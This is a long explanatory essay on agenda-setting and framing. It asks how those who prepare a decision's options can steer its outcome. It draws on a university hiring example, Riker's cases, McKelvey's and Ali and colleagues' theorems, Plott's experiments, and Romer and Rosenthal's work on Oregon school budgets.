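# Whether agents can steer outcomes by shaping which options are generated and framed

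## What it means to steer a decision through its options

Decision-makers seldom assemble their options themselves. A minister picks from options that officials drafted, and a patient picks from the treatments that a doctor mentioned. Whoever prepares the options, whether a person, an institution or an AI system, can influence the result without voting or giving an order. Political scientists call this influence agenda-setting, economists and psychologists speak of framing and "choice architecture", and philosophers treat some of it as a kind of manipulation. They agree that it exists but disagree quite sharply about how much it can affect decisions.

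### A hiring search

*Search Process (Unclassified/Classified Benefits Eligible)* (2019) sets out the hiring procedure of one university college. A search committee, typically of three to five people, runs the search, and a dean makes the appointment. The committee drafts the position description and plans the advertising. Suppose forty people apply. The members rank them, cut some at once, interview others by phone or video, keep a few in reserve, and bring a smaller group in for a second interview. The committee's chair then sends the dean a memorandum that recommends at least two acceptable candidates and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. If it names exactly two, the dean can offer one of them the job, interview more applicants, or declare a failed search.

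The committee does not hire anybody. It does, however, touch the decision at three stages.

Steering starts with how the options are generated. A job description that asks for ten years' experience, or an advertisement that runs in a single journal, largely determines who the forty applicants will be. Someone who would have been excellent but never saw the advertisement has no file, so neither the committee nor the dean ever rejects her.

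Next the committee selects two of the forty names. This stage does leave a record, since the other thirty-eight files are still in the system, but the dean has to look for them.

The last step is framing, in which the memorandum's author has to put one name above the other and decide whether to list a candidate's three years outside academia under strengths or weaknesses.

### The terms

The committee in this story is the *setter*, the agent that generates, selects or describes the options. The dean is the *chooser*, who makes the final choice. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, used "setter" for an official who puts a budget to the voters.

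The *feasible set*, Y, contains every option that the college could carry out within the rules, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Besides the pool of forty, it includes people who never applied but would have taken the job, and possibilities that nobody raised, such as splitting the post in two. The *menu*, S, is the part of Y that the setter shows to the chooser, here the two finalists, so S ⊆ Y. The letters come from *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026). An *omission* is a feasible option that the setter leaves off the menu, on purpose or by oversight. By this definition every search produces dozens of omissions, nearly all of them harmless because the dean would not have chosen them anyway. The *fallback* is what happens if the chooser rejects everything on the menu, here either more interviews or a failed search.

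Textbook economics leaves little room for omitted options. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), a choice problem is a non-empty subset of all the alternatives, and a rational individual is aware of the possible alternatives whenever she chooses and takes the one she ranks highest. The dean fully fits this description with respect to S but not Y, and the theory does not cover who cut Y down to S.

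Suppose that the dean, given all forty files and the time to read them, would rank Okafor first, Lindqvist second and Marsh third, but the committee wants Lindqvist. It sends up only Lindqvist and Marsh, and the dean correctly picks Lindqvist, who is the better of the two by the dean's own standards. Lindqvist doesn't have to be the dean's second choice for this to work. If the committee must send two names, it can get any applicant except the one the dean ranks fortieth, by pairing its favourite with somebody the dean likes less. The committee does need to know the dean's tastes fairly well. The dean must also take the memorandum as it comes and prefer the committee's favourite to the fallback, which is a lot to assume.

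Framing can change a choice while the menu stays the same. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write a choice problem as a pair, where A is the set of alternatives on offer (S in the notation above) and f is the *frame*, observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice. Wording, order, grouping, comparisons and defaults can all serve as frames. One of their examples is a chooser who satisfices, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, by going down a list and taking the first option whose value passes some threshold. Suppose the dean values Lindqvist at 8 and Marsh at 7, and will settle for anyone above 6. Whichever of the two the memorandum lists first gets the job, even though the menu, the candidates' merits and the dean's opinion of them are the same either way.

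Some institutions try to remove this influence. At Rutgers, the hiring unit presents its finalist to the dean along with any other candidates who may be offered the post, "usually in an unranked order", though one name still has to be listed first.

Salant and Rubinstein caution that information a rational chooser would want to weigh is not a frame. If a referee reported that Marsh falsified data, the sentence in the memorandum reporting it is evidence, and a committee that drops the sentence has withheld a fact. Evidence is harder to distinguish from framing in most real memoranda, where the author picks five true things to say about a candidate out of fifty.

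Their model also complicates the common phrase "what the chooser would have picked otherwise". For any set of alternatives, Salant and Rubinstein collect every option the chooser would take under at least one frame. For the satisficing dean that collection is {Lindqvist, Marsh}, so there is no single answer to whom she would have hired from those two without the committee's influence, because any list she reads will be in some order. The effect of omitting an option is often easier to judge. If the dean would have taken Okafor from the full pool under any sensible presentation, then leaving Okafor out changed the outcome.

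### Influence without breaking a rule

The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that this definition covers physical force, coercion and honest persuasion as well as manipulation. The committee that left out Okafor has power in Dahl's sense, but it gained that power in an unusual way.

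The committee steered the dean's decision by leaving a name off its memorandum. It did not take the decision from her by force, or use a threat or a bribe, which would have left the decision with her but changed what she stood to gain or lose from each candidate. Everything it wrote about the finalists, Lindqvist and Marsh, is true, so it gave her no false beliefs about them. It also broke no rule, such as one requiring a particular qualification, and both finalists are acceptable hires. An auditor who checks the memorandum line by line against the files and the college's rules will find nothing wrong with it, because the missing name is not there to check. Checks on what a setter puts forward are poor at catching omissions.

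Philosophers have had some trouble classifying this sort of influence. Noggle separates psychological manipulation, which works on the target's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the target's circumstances, and suggests that the first resembles a trick and the second a trap. A trick gets the target to prefer one option while the others stay available, whereas a trap closes options that used to be open. Framing is clearly closer to a trick. Omission has features of both, since the rules still allow the dean to hire Okafor, but she can't choose that option as long as she doesn't think of it. Keith Dowding's account, which Noggle quotes, accommodates such cases. It holds that a manipulator restricts the target's alternatives without the target understanding it, often through the target's ignorance of other alternatives. Joseph Raz's narrower view, included in the Stanford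 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), fits framing well but omission rather badly, because it holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and distorts how the person decides.

In determining who controls an outcome, the mechanism matters more than whether we call it manipulation. If a committee forgets Okafor because her file was in the wrong folder, it hasn't manipulated anyone, but the dean still ends up with Lindqvist, as would have happened if the committee had left Okafor out on purpose.

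### Somebody has to prepare the options

A setter's influence on a decision is not by itself evidence of bad intent. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, begin by observing that decision makers "do not make choices in a vacuum", and they call whoever creates the environment of a choice a choice architect. The dean asked for a committee because she did not want to read forty files. If she had read them all herself, she would still have read them in some order, probably with less care towards the end.

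Medical law limits which options a doctor may leave out. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court (2023) considered a doctor who had not offered a patient anti-inflammatory drugs because she judged them inappropriate for him. The court gave a hypothetical in which ten treatments are possible, each supported by a responsible body of medical opinion. The doctor concludes that only four are reasonable for this patient, and a responsible body of opinion supports that conclusion too. The doctor is not negligent in failing to mention the other six. But she must describe all four, not just the ones she prefers, as well as the option of no treatment if that is reasonable, and explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each.

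The judges described this approach as an application of their court's earlier decision in *Montgomery*. In that case, a doctor did not tell a diabetic patient that diabetic women giving birth vaginally face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will not pass through the pelvis. She expected the patient to ask for a caesarean section if told, and she thought caesareans were not in mothers' interests. This complication occurred and left the child with severe disabilities, and the court held that the doctor had breached her duty. She seems to have meant well, but she withheld the risk because of what the patient would have chosen on learning it, whereas the doctor in the hypothetical leaves out treatments on clinical grounds, which are hers to judge.

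Some influence is inevitable, but that does not excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people, and who takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The political scientist William Riker came closer to excusing the agenda setter when he defended the chairperson of an aviation club who arranged the club's votes to favour the aircraft he wanted. Riker argued that no agenda could have been neutral as to outcome. Noggle finds this argument less persuasive when Riker extends it to drawing electoral districts, because even if no map is uniquely correct, it does not follow that all maps are equally legitimate. Likewise, the lack of a uniquely correct shortlist does not make all shortlists equally legitimate.

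### Three views, and where they part

One group of theorists holds that whoever sets the options, the setter, largely decides the outcome. E. E. Schattschneider put this view in its best-known form in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association: "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" (Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*). A modern version concerns the *agenda*, meaning the proposals a group votes on and their order. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that, under a certain condition on preferences, a setter who makes proposals one after another gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, even when the voters are sophisticated.

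Others reply that the chooser's own powers limit the setter, above all the power to say no. The value of that power depends on the fallback. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal studied Oregon school districts, where before 1987 a failed budget vote often left a district with zero or very low spending. They found that once the state guaranteed at least the previous year's nominal budget, threatening voters with the fallback became much less effective.

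The remaining view holds that most menus contain something good enough, and that more harm comes from *reasoning errors*, in which the chooser fails to pick the best option on the menu by her own standards and on the information available. For example, a dean might hire Marsh because lunch went well, even though the shortlist included someone who better met her own criteria.

Nobody denies that menus matter or that deans make mistakes, so these positions are partly compatible. They differ on matters of fact and degree. One is whether the dean would notice that someone like Okafor was missing and do anything about it. Under the college's procedure, she approves the committee's membership and the position description, and she sees the résumés of everyone who advances to the second round. She therefore has chances to notice, though people in her position may not use them. Another is how far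 the wording and order of a memorandum can move her when the two names stay the same. Experimenters have measured framing effects for decades, and their results vary a good deal. Findings about people may not carry over if the committee is an AI system that screens applications, or if the dean is an AI system. Findings about decisions that the chooser can revisit next year may also not carry over to *irreversible* ones, which nobody can undo without a loss comparable to what was at stake.

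Suppose that Okafor, whom the dean values at 10, was the best person the college could have hired, with Lindqvist at 8 and Marsh at 7 as before. If only Lindqvist and Marsh are sent up, the dean loses 2. This is the *menu loss*, the value of the best feasible option minus the value of the best option on the menu. If she then hires Marsh, she loses another 1. This is the *choice loss*, the value of the best option on the menu minus the value of the one she chose. These figures are invented, and with a different pair of finalists the choice loss could be larger than the menu loss. Only evidence can settle which loss tends to be larger in real decisions.

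## The case that whoever sets the options decides the outcome

In his 1960 book *The Semisovereign People*, Schattschneider repeated his line about the definition of alternatives and gave his reason for it. A public can't fight over everything at once, so whoever decides which conflict it has also decides who sides with whom and, very often, who wins.

Two years later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* used this point to criticize how Robert Dahl and his followers studied city politics. Dahl examined decisions a city had made to see whose proposals were adopted. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this misses the power a person exercises by keeping an issue from coming up. They describe a professor who privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing once there, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to be a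 minority of one. Nobody outvotes him, so a researcher who reads the minutes will find no sign that anyone opposed the policy.

This argument is hard to support with evidence. If the professor had spoken and lost by forty votes to one, whoever frightened him into silence didn't change the outcome. To show that whoever set the options decided the outcome, one has to know what the group would have done with different proposals, and minutes don't record that. Riker tried to work it out from old roll calls. Other political scientists have proved theorems about voters whose preferences they assume, or run experiments in which they pay people to prefer one option to another.

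### Riker and the school bill

Riker's *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) describes *heresthetic*, his term for the art of winning by rearranging a decision. A heresthetician takes people's preferences as given, whereas an orator tries to change them. He might change the order of the votes, introduce a new issue that splits the other side, or vote against his own preference at an early stage to get a better result later.

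One of Riker's best-known cases is a 1956 bill to fund school construction. The US House of Representatives adopted an amendment that denied the money to areas with segregated schools, then voted down the amended bill. Riker argued that a majority had wanted school aid and that the bill failed because of the amendment. He gave more than one explanation of how this happened, and Gerry Mackie disputes his explanations in *Democracy Defended* (2003).

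The House could pass the original bill, the amended bill or no bill. The amendment passed, so a majority apparently preferred the amended bill to the original. The amended bill then failed, so a majority preferred no bill to the amended one. If a majority also preferred the original bill to no bill, as Riker believed, the three comparisons form a *majority cycle*, in which every option loses to one of the others. This can happen even when every member has a consistent ranking, because a different majority forms for each comparison. Southern members who wanted the money without the condition could join supporters of aid in preferring the original bill to no bill, and join opponents of aid in preferring no bill to the amended one.

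Riker's alternative explanation doesn't require a cycle. Some opponents of aid may have voted for an amendment they didn't want because they expected it to sink the bill. In that case, the original bill may have been able to beat each of the other outcomes in a head-to-head vote, and a minority defeated it by attaching the amendment.

Both explanations assume that a majority supported the original bill, but the House never took a final vote on it. Mackie challenges Riker's interpretations and builds on a third account of the votes, which Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers published in 1990. His most concrete criticism concerns another of Riker's cases, the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, an attempt to bar slavery from any territory the United States gained from Mexico. Riker found a cycle there too, but according to *Democracy Defended*, he had misread a vote in the Congressional record, and correcting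 the error removes the cycle. The appropriation to which the Proviso was attached first failed through "mischiefs and blunders".

Riker drew a broad conclusion from these cases. As Mackie summarizes the argument in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, different voting systems produce different outcomes from the same preferences, and Riker took this as a reason to doubt that majority rule is even intelligible. Ingham (2013) thinks Riker got the implications of cycles backwards, but he does not accept Mackie's rebuttal either. He thinks Mackie "greatly overstates" the case against cycles being common, and he sees no solid evidence that deliberation eliminates them.

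Old roll calls are weak evidence either way on the narrower question of whether agenda setters decide outcomes. Showing that a cycle existed requires knowing how members ranked at least three options, but members typically vote on only some of the pairs, so historians have to guess the rest. One attraction of theoretical models is that the rankings are known.

### McKelvey's theorem

When a group disagrees along a single dimension, such as how much to spend, cycles usually don't arise. If everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the median voter's ideal beats any other amount. Against a higher amount, for example, the median voter and everyone who wants to spend less form a majority. A setter can keep the median voter's ideal off the ballot but can't move the group away from it through a series of honest votes.

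Once policies differ along two or more dimensions, there is generally no such unbeatable option. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority cycles can then include every possible policy. This means a series of proposals, each beating the last by a majority, can lead from any policy to any other, however unpopular. A setter who knows the voters' preferences and chooses the sequence of proposals can therefore reach whatever outcome she likes.

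For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are to divide $90 by majority vote. Each cares only about their own share, and each gets $30 if no proposal passes. The chair doesn't vote but wants as much as possible to go to Chloe. He first proposes $45 each for Ana and Ben and nothing for Chloe, and Ana and Ben vote for it. Next he proposes $50 for Ana and $40 for Chloe, and both vote for it because it gives them more than they have. Then he proposes $5 for Ben and $85 for Chloe. Ben now has nothing, so he votes yes, as does Chloe. Although Ana and Ben together were a majority throughout, their combined share fell from $60 to $5.

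Each of these votes makes sense if it is the last one, and McKelvey's agenda setter depends on voters who treat every vote as the last. Ana's mistake was to approve the first proposal without considering what the chair would do next.

### Four policies and three voters

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, the journal version of the paper on agenda control introduced earlier, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. A setter who has no vote faces three voters and four policies. The setter ranks the policies w, x, y, z, from best to worst. The voters rank them as follows:

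- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

The fallback is z, which the setter likes least. In each round she proposes a policy, and the voters choose by majority between her proposal and the current policy. The winner becomes the current policy for the next round, and the group adopts the winner of the last round.

Suppose three voters don't look ahead, and the group starts with option z. The setter proposes y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z. She then proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y. Finally, she proposes w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. The group adopts w, the setter's favourite, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

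Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast objected in 1984 that experienced legislators don't vote like this. They anticipate where a sequence of votes will lead and judge each proposal by its final result. Suppose the setter announces the same agenda in advance: y, then x, then w. In the last vote, w would beat x but lose to y or z. If y wins the first vote, a vote for x in the second is therefore a vote for w, and a vote against x is a vote for y. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y, so they reject x. The first vote then decides whether the final result is y or z, and y wins, even though the setter wanted w.

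She can improve on this by proposing x first and y second. If x passes, it will beat y in the second vote. If x fails, y will beat z. So the first vote is in effect between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 choose x. Voter 1 would much rather keep z, but z will be replaced whichever way he votes.

If the agenda is fixed in advance, x is the best the setter can get. Shepsle and Weingast showed that such a setter is limited to policies that the fallback does not *cover*. One policy covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every policy that beats it also beats the other. Here the fallback, z, covers w, because z beats w and so does y, the only policy that beats z. But z does not cover x, because y beats z and loses to x. McKelvey showed in 1986 that this limit tightens as the voters' ideal policies move closer together, with the set of policies the setter can reach shrinking towards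 the fallback.

For some time, then, the theory suggested that foresight was a decent defence against a setter.

### A setter who adapts

In most legislatures, the person who controls proposals can change the next one after seeing the result of the last vote. Ali and colleagues gave their setter this freedom, which doesn't obviously help her. She can tailor each proposal to the current policy, but she can no longer commit to an agenda, so voters know she will press for more whenever she can get it.

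In the four-policy example it helps her a great deal. The way to see this is to start from the third and last round.

In round three, the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that beat the current one. If z is the current policy, only y beats it, so the group ends at y. If it is y, only x beats it, so the group ends at x. If it is x, both w and z beat it, and she picks w. If it is w, she keeps it.

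In round two, if z stands, she proposes y. The voters know that keeping z will lead to y in the last round and that accepting y will lead to x. A majority, voters 1 and 2, prefers x to y, so the proposal passes. If y stands, she proposes x. Accepting x leads to w and keeping y leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so this proposal passes too. If x stands, the group will end at w whatever it does in this round.

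In round one, the fallback is z and she proposes y. If the voters reject y, z remains the fallback with two rounds to go, and the final outcome will be x. If they accept it, y becomes the fallback and the final outcome will be w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes in round one, followed by x in round two and w in round three.

| Policy that stands | Result with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
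|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

The same proposals that fooled the short-sighted voters pass again in the same order, this time because the voters look ahead. Voter 1 first votes to replace z, his favourite, with y, the policy he likes least, because he can't keep z. Voters 2 and 3 would choose y over z in the last round if they got that far, so his actual choice is between w and x.

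The setter could skip the detour and propose w in the first round. Voters 1 and 3 would accept it because rejecting it leads to x. The group would move in a single vote from z to a policy that every member likes less.

Better reasoning would not protect this group, because nobody in it makes a reasoning error. The voters lack a way to make promises to each other. Any two of them could save z by refusing every proposal to the end. But when the setter offers y in the last round, voters 2 and 3 both want to accept, and the others know it.

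The general result turns on a condition that Ali and colleagues call *manipulability*. A decision is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is some other policy that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer to it. The example meets the condition: from z there is y, from y there is x, and from x there is w. Suppose there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. The theorem is that the setter then gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the fallback, if and only if the decision is manipulable. ("Equilibrium" here means that everyone's plan is the best response to everyone else's at every stage, and that voters vote as if their own vote were decisive.)

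The proof generalises the table. Write φ(p) for the setter's favourite among p itself and the policies that beat p by a majority. With one round left and p standing, the group ends at φ(p). With two rounds left, refusing her proposal leads to φ(p), so voters compare φ(p) with the result of accepting. She can therefore obtain her favourite among φ(p) and the policies that beat it, which is φ(φ(p)). Each extra round applies φ once more, which either moves the outcome up the setter's ranking or leaves it unchanged. Manipulability means that φ leaves only her top-ranked policy unchanged, so with four policies the group reaches it in at most three rounds.

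### When the condition holds

Without manipulability, the setter can fail to get her favorite policy however many rounds she has. Suppose the majorities in the example change so that x beats z and w, and w beats y, while y still beats z. There is now no policy that both the setter and a majority prefer to x. If z is in place in the last round, she will propose x. The voters know this, so they reject any proposal that would lead to w, and she gets x.

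This setter would do better if she could commit in advance to proposing w first and then y if w fails. The voters would accept w to avoid y. Without that commitment, the threat of y is not credible, because in the second round she would rather propose x than y.

So the strength of the case depends on how often real decisions are manipulable. In the standard model of politics, where each person has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it, that depends mostly on the number of policy dimensions. With one dimension, a decision is manipulable only if the setter agrees with the median voter, because otherwise she can't improve on any policy between her ideal and the median's. With two, it isn't manipulable if her ideal lies outside the region enclosed by the voters' ideals. With three or more, it is manipulable for almost every arrangement of ideal points.

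The reason for the jump at three dimensions is geometric. From any policy that isn't the setter's ideal, a small step at right angles to the direction she wants to go barely hurts her, because her loss grows only with the square of the step's length. In three dimensions these sideways steps fill a plane, and unless the ideal points line up in a special way, a majority favors some direction within it. The setter proposes a step in that direction, tilted slightly towards her own ideal. The tilt is small enough that the majority still gains, but large enough to outweigh her loss from the sideways step. She can then do the same from the new policy.

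Surprisingly, this works even when the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs. This is where the adaptive setter differs most from one with a fixed agenda, who could hardly move the group at all.

A setter can also create the conditions she needs. If the group is deciding a question with one or two dimensions, she can bundle it with another issue, even one already settled to her liking. She can also offer payments. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe again have $30 each, but now they look ahead, and the chair can keep whatever they don't. With one round left, he can take Chloe's $30 as long as he leaves Ana and Ben a penny better off. With two rounds, the cheapest votes to secure are Chloe's, because she would otherwise end up with nothing, and either Ana's or Ben's, so he ends up with about $60. With three rounds, he gets nearly all $90. Ali and colleagues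 prove that once a setter can attach transfers to a proposal, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule, and that she has the same power under any voting rule that gives no individual a veto. In equilibrium, the setter doesn't pay out the money she uses to attract votes.

The theorem assumes that there is one setter, with no rival who can make proposals, that everybody knows everybody's preferences, and that there is a deadline, which the setter needs. For a finite list of policies, manipulability is possible but far from guaranteed, and the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with the list. For policies that vary continuously, such as budgets, Ali and colleagues show that the setter can get as close to her ideal as she likes within a number of rounds that doesn't depend on how finely the options are divided. The most general version of that result also requires voters to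 break ties consistently. If they can resolve the same tie differently at different times, the divide-the-money game has equilibria in which the setter gets less.

A more basic restriction is that the result concerns groups. A majority can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, but a single dean with a consistent ranking cannot. The first proposal such a dean accepts already gives the setter as much as any later one could. The same is true of a group with one option that beats all the others, unless that option is the setter's favourite. To steer an individual, a setter has to leave options out or describe them differently.

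Within groups, though, the kind of procedure the theory describes is common. *No Way Out* (2025) lists academic committees, international negotiations and boardrooms among the bodies that decide by a series of two-way votes. Some indirect evidence also suggests that control of proposals is valuable. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. The theorem would predict that a chair in a manipulable setting gets everything she wants, and neither finding shows that.

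### The flying club and the laboratory

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tested the idea on friends in their large flying club, the one whose chairperson Riker defended. The club was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and Levine and Plott had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Plott and Levine (1978) report in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that preliminary meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

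They controlled the groupings in which the club considered its options. An invented example shows why groupings matter. Suppose the club must choose among a fleet of large planes, a fleet of small planes and a mixed fleet. Forty members rank them large, mixed, small; 35 rank them small, mixed, large; and 25 rank them mixed, large, small. In head-to-head votes, the mixed fleet would beat the large one by 60 to 40 and the small one by 65 to 35.

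Now suppose the chair first asks whether the planes should all be of one type or mixed. If members vote for the side that contains their favourite, 75 of them choose a single type, which eliminates the mixed fleet. Large planes then beat small ones by 65 to 35. If the chair had first asked whether the club wanted any small planes, 60 members would have said yes and the mixed fleet would have won. Neither question is worded in a biased way, and the chair hides no options.

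The trick would fail in this case if members looked ahead. The 35 members who like small planes best would see that a vote for a single type leads to large planes, which they like least, so they would vote for a mix of types. The effect of groupings therefore depends on how far ahead members look, which we can learn only by observation.

Levine and Plott added laboratory experiments to the club's vote. They concluded that within some range of circumstances one can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they said they didn't yet know the limits of that range. In the companion article, *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), they observe that groups narrow their options before they vote, for example through committee reports, by common consent or because the chairman does it for them. The two articles aren't independent confirmations, because both grew out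 of a single working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975). The flying club evidence also comes from only one meeting, arranged by people who wanted a particular result and had a theory to prove.

An obvious objection to the experiments was that the participants could hardly talk to one another. Real committee members gossip, make deals and warn each other about the chair, and several theories and some related experiments suggested that the agenda would matter less as communication increased. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) tested this in a setting that encouraged discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose. This result is important to the case because talking is the most natural way for members to discover where an agenda is leading them. However, it comes from the same small circle of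 researchers, and being able to talk is not the same as being able to make binding agreements.

Nearly forty years later, Plott and Merlob (2017) took the idea further in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*. Groups of ten people had to choose one of fifteen options. An administrator knew something about their preferences and had a target option in mind. He could split the group into two subcommittees, pick the members and chairperson of each, and decide which of the fifteen options each would consider and which of these would be its default if it failed to agree. He could not add or remove options from the overall list, offer bribes or dictate a choice. Each subcommittee chose one option by majority rule, and then all ten people voted between the two winners.

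The administrator's target must win in one subcommittee and then beat the other subcommittee's choice. He can assign the target to a subcommittee whose members like it, and pick the other subcommittee's members and options so that it chooses something the target can beat. He has to keep the two subcommittees from coordinating, because their members might otherwise foresee the result and block it. He can't secure an option that would lose to every other option in a vote of all ten members, but that limit still leaves him many options.

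Plott and Merlob repeated this with different targets and different assignments of preferences to people. The groups tended to choose the target, and for the reasons the theory gives. Each subcommittee usually settled on an option that no majority of its members wanted to replace. The reasons matter because a design that succeeds by luck might not work on a larger group.

Nobody told the participants what the administrator wanted or why he divided them up as he did, and they thought the procedure was fair, as Plott and Merlob had expected. Plott and Merlob note that a group might strongly reject both the procedure and its purpose if it knew what they were. They suspect that keeping a group uninformed may be the key to steering it, and they leave how a group might defend itself to later work.

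## The case that the chooser's powers bound the setter

A group that distrusts its setter can protect itself by voting no, even if it doesn't know what the setter wants. A single chooser can do the same. Suppose the dean values Lindqvist at 8, Marsh at 7, and another round of interviews at 7.5. If a search committee that wants Marsh leaves out every better candidate, the dean will still turn Marsh down. But if another round is worth only 5 to her because term starts in two weeks, she will take Marsh.

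The power to refuse protects choosers more when the fallback is good. Some choosers are also protected because they can propose their own options, or because they agree with each other enough that the order of the votes makes no difference.

### A take-it-or-leave-it budget

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a fallback matters in votes on public budgets. Their setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget she can get. Only she can propose a budget, and the voters can't make a counter-offer. If a majority rejects her proposal, the district gets a fallback budget that the law fixes in advance.

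Suppose each voter has an ideal budget and finds a dollar too much just as bad as a dollar too little. Each then votes yes whenever the midpoint between the proposal, E, and the fallback, r, is no higher than their ideal. The proposal passes if at least half the voters have ideals at or above that midpoint, so the median voter's ideal, m, must be at least (E + r)/2. The largest budget the setter can obtain is therefore 2m − r.

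If the median voter's ideal budget is 100 and the fallback is 0, the setter gets 200, which leaves the voter no better off than if the district had spent nothing. With a fallback of 80, she gets 120. Each dollar added to the fallback lowers her budget by a dollar until the fallback reaches 100. From that point on, no increase can win a majority, and the best she can do is leave the fallback in place.

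The direction of the effect holds even without the symmetric preferences that the exact formula requires. Romer and Rosenthal prove that as long as the fallback is below the median ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that the setter can get approved. One consequence, which they call "seemingly perverse", is that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because officials who must ask for every dollar can threaten to close the schools.

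Romer and Rosenthal therefore warned Congress about a bill at the time that proposed reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal thought it might instead strengthen the agencies that run programmes Congress would hate to lose.

Another of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The better the old bridge, the less voters will agree to spend on the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can get approval for a replacement so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one.

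Both camps can use this model. A setter who gets 200 from people who want 100 has a great deal of power, without hiding anything or misleading anyone. But her power depends on a fallback she didn't choose, and anyone who raises the fallback takes that power away.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon offered a good test because a school district could levy a certain amount without a vote but needed a majority for anything above it. A formula set this amount based on the district's 1916 spending, growing by 6% a year, so superintendents in the 1970s had no say in it. The amount varied widely and was zero in many districts. If voters could always hold out for the median budget, the amount should not have affected spending once researchers allowed for income and similar differences between districts.

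Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that schools could not open on a fallback budget below about $211 per student. Districts just under that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just over it, with a range of roughly 4% to 25% based on the standard error. This is good evidence that the threat of closure gave setters some advantage.

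Above the line, the results don't fit 2m − r. Proposals were about 14% higher for each doubling of the fallback. Ladha and colleagues note that a higher fallback could raise or lower proposals when setters can't predict who will vote. Another possible explanation is that places that spent heavily on schools in 1916 still cared more about them in 1971. Either way, the 1971 evidence supports the model's account of a disastrous fallback much better than its account of a disappointing one.

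The estimates also suggest that voters responded to the fallback they had in mind. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student whether or not a budget passed, which would have given nearly all of them enough to keep their schools open. Voters behaved as if this money didn't exist. A setter could therefore benefit from a threat of closure that was much weaker than her voters believed.

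Rejecting a budget didn't win voters much of a concession either. Voters in 42 of the districts rejected the first proposal. The setter then proposed the same budget again in 16 of these districts, asked for slightly more in three, and cut it by more than 2% in only ten. Even so, 25 of the 42 passed a budget at the second attempt, 13 at the third and the last four at the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suspect that as closure came nearer, more parents turned out and some opponents changed their minds.

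Rejections did occasionally close schools. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of Oregon's 303 districts still had to ask their voters for a levy every year, and that several had shut their schools after losing. In May 1987 Oregonians passed a measure to prevent such closures, with 55.5% of the vote according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*. It let a district whose budget failed keep levying the amount its voters had last approved.

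This "safety net" ran until 1990. Corcoran and colleagues found the drop in setters' power by comparing the same state before and after the change. This is more convincing than comparing districts in a single year, since districts with different fallbacks may also differ in other ways.

In the model, however, the safety net can also keep spending above what voters want. A district that had a fallback of 0 and had already approved 200 now has a fallback of 200. The superintendent can't raise the budget further, but she has no reason to propose a cut either. Voters who want 100 can vote no every year and still pay 200 in nominal dollars, the figure the law guaranteed, though inflation will reduce its real value.

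### How hard setters push

Feng and Ruggieri (2025), in *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, count 3,528 school referendums in Wisconsin between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 58.8% of them by an average of 10.5 percentage points, and rejected the others by an average of 9.6. If superintendents knew exactly what voters would accept, they would ask for the most they could get, and every referendum would pass narrowly. Feng and Ruggieri were studying house prices, not agenda control, but margins this wide suggest that setters often ask for less than they could get and often ask for too much.

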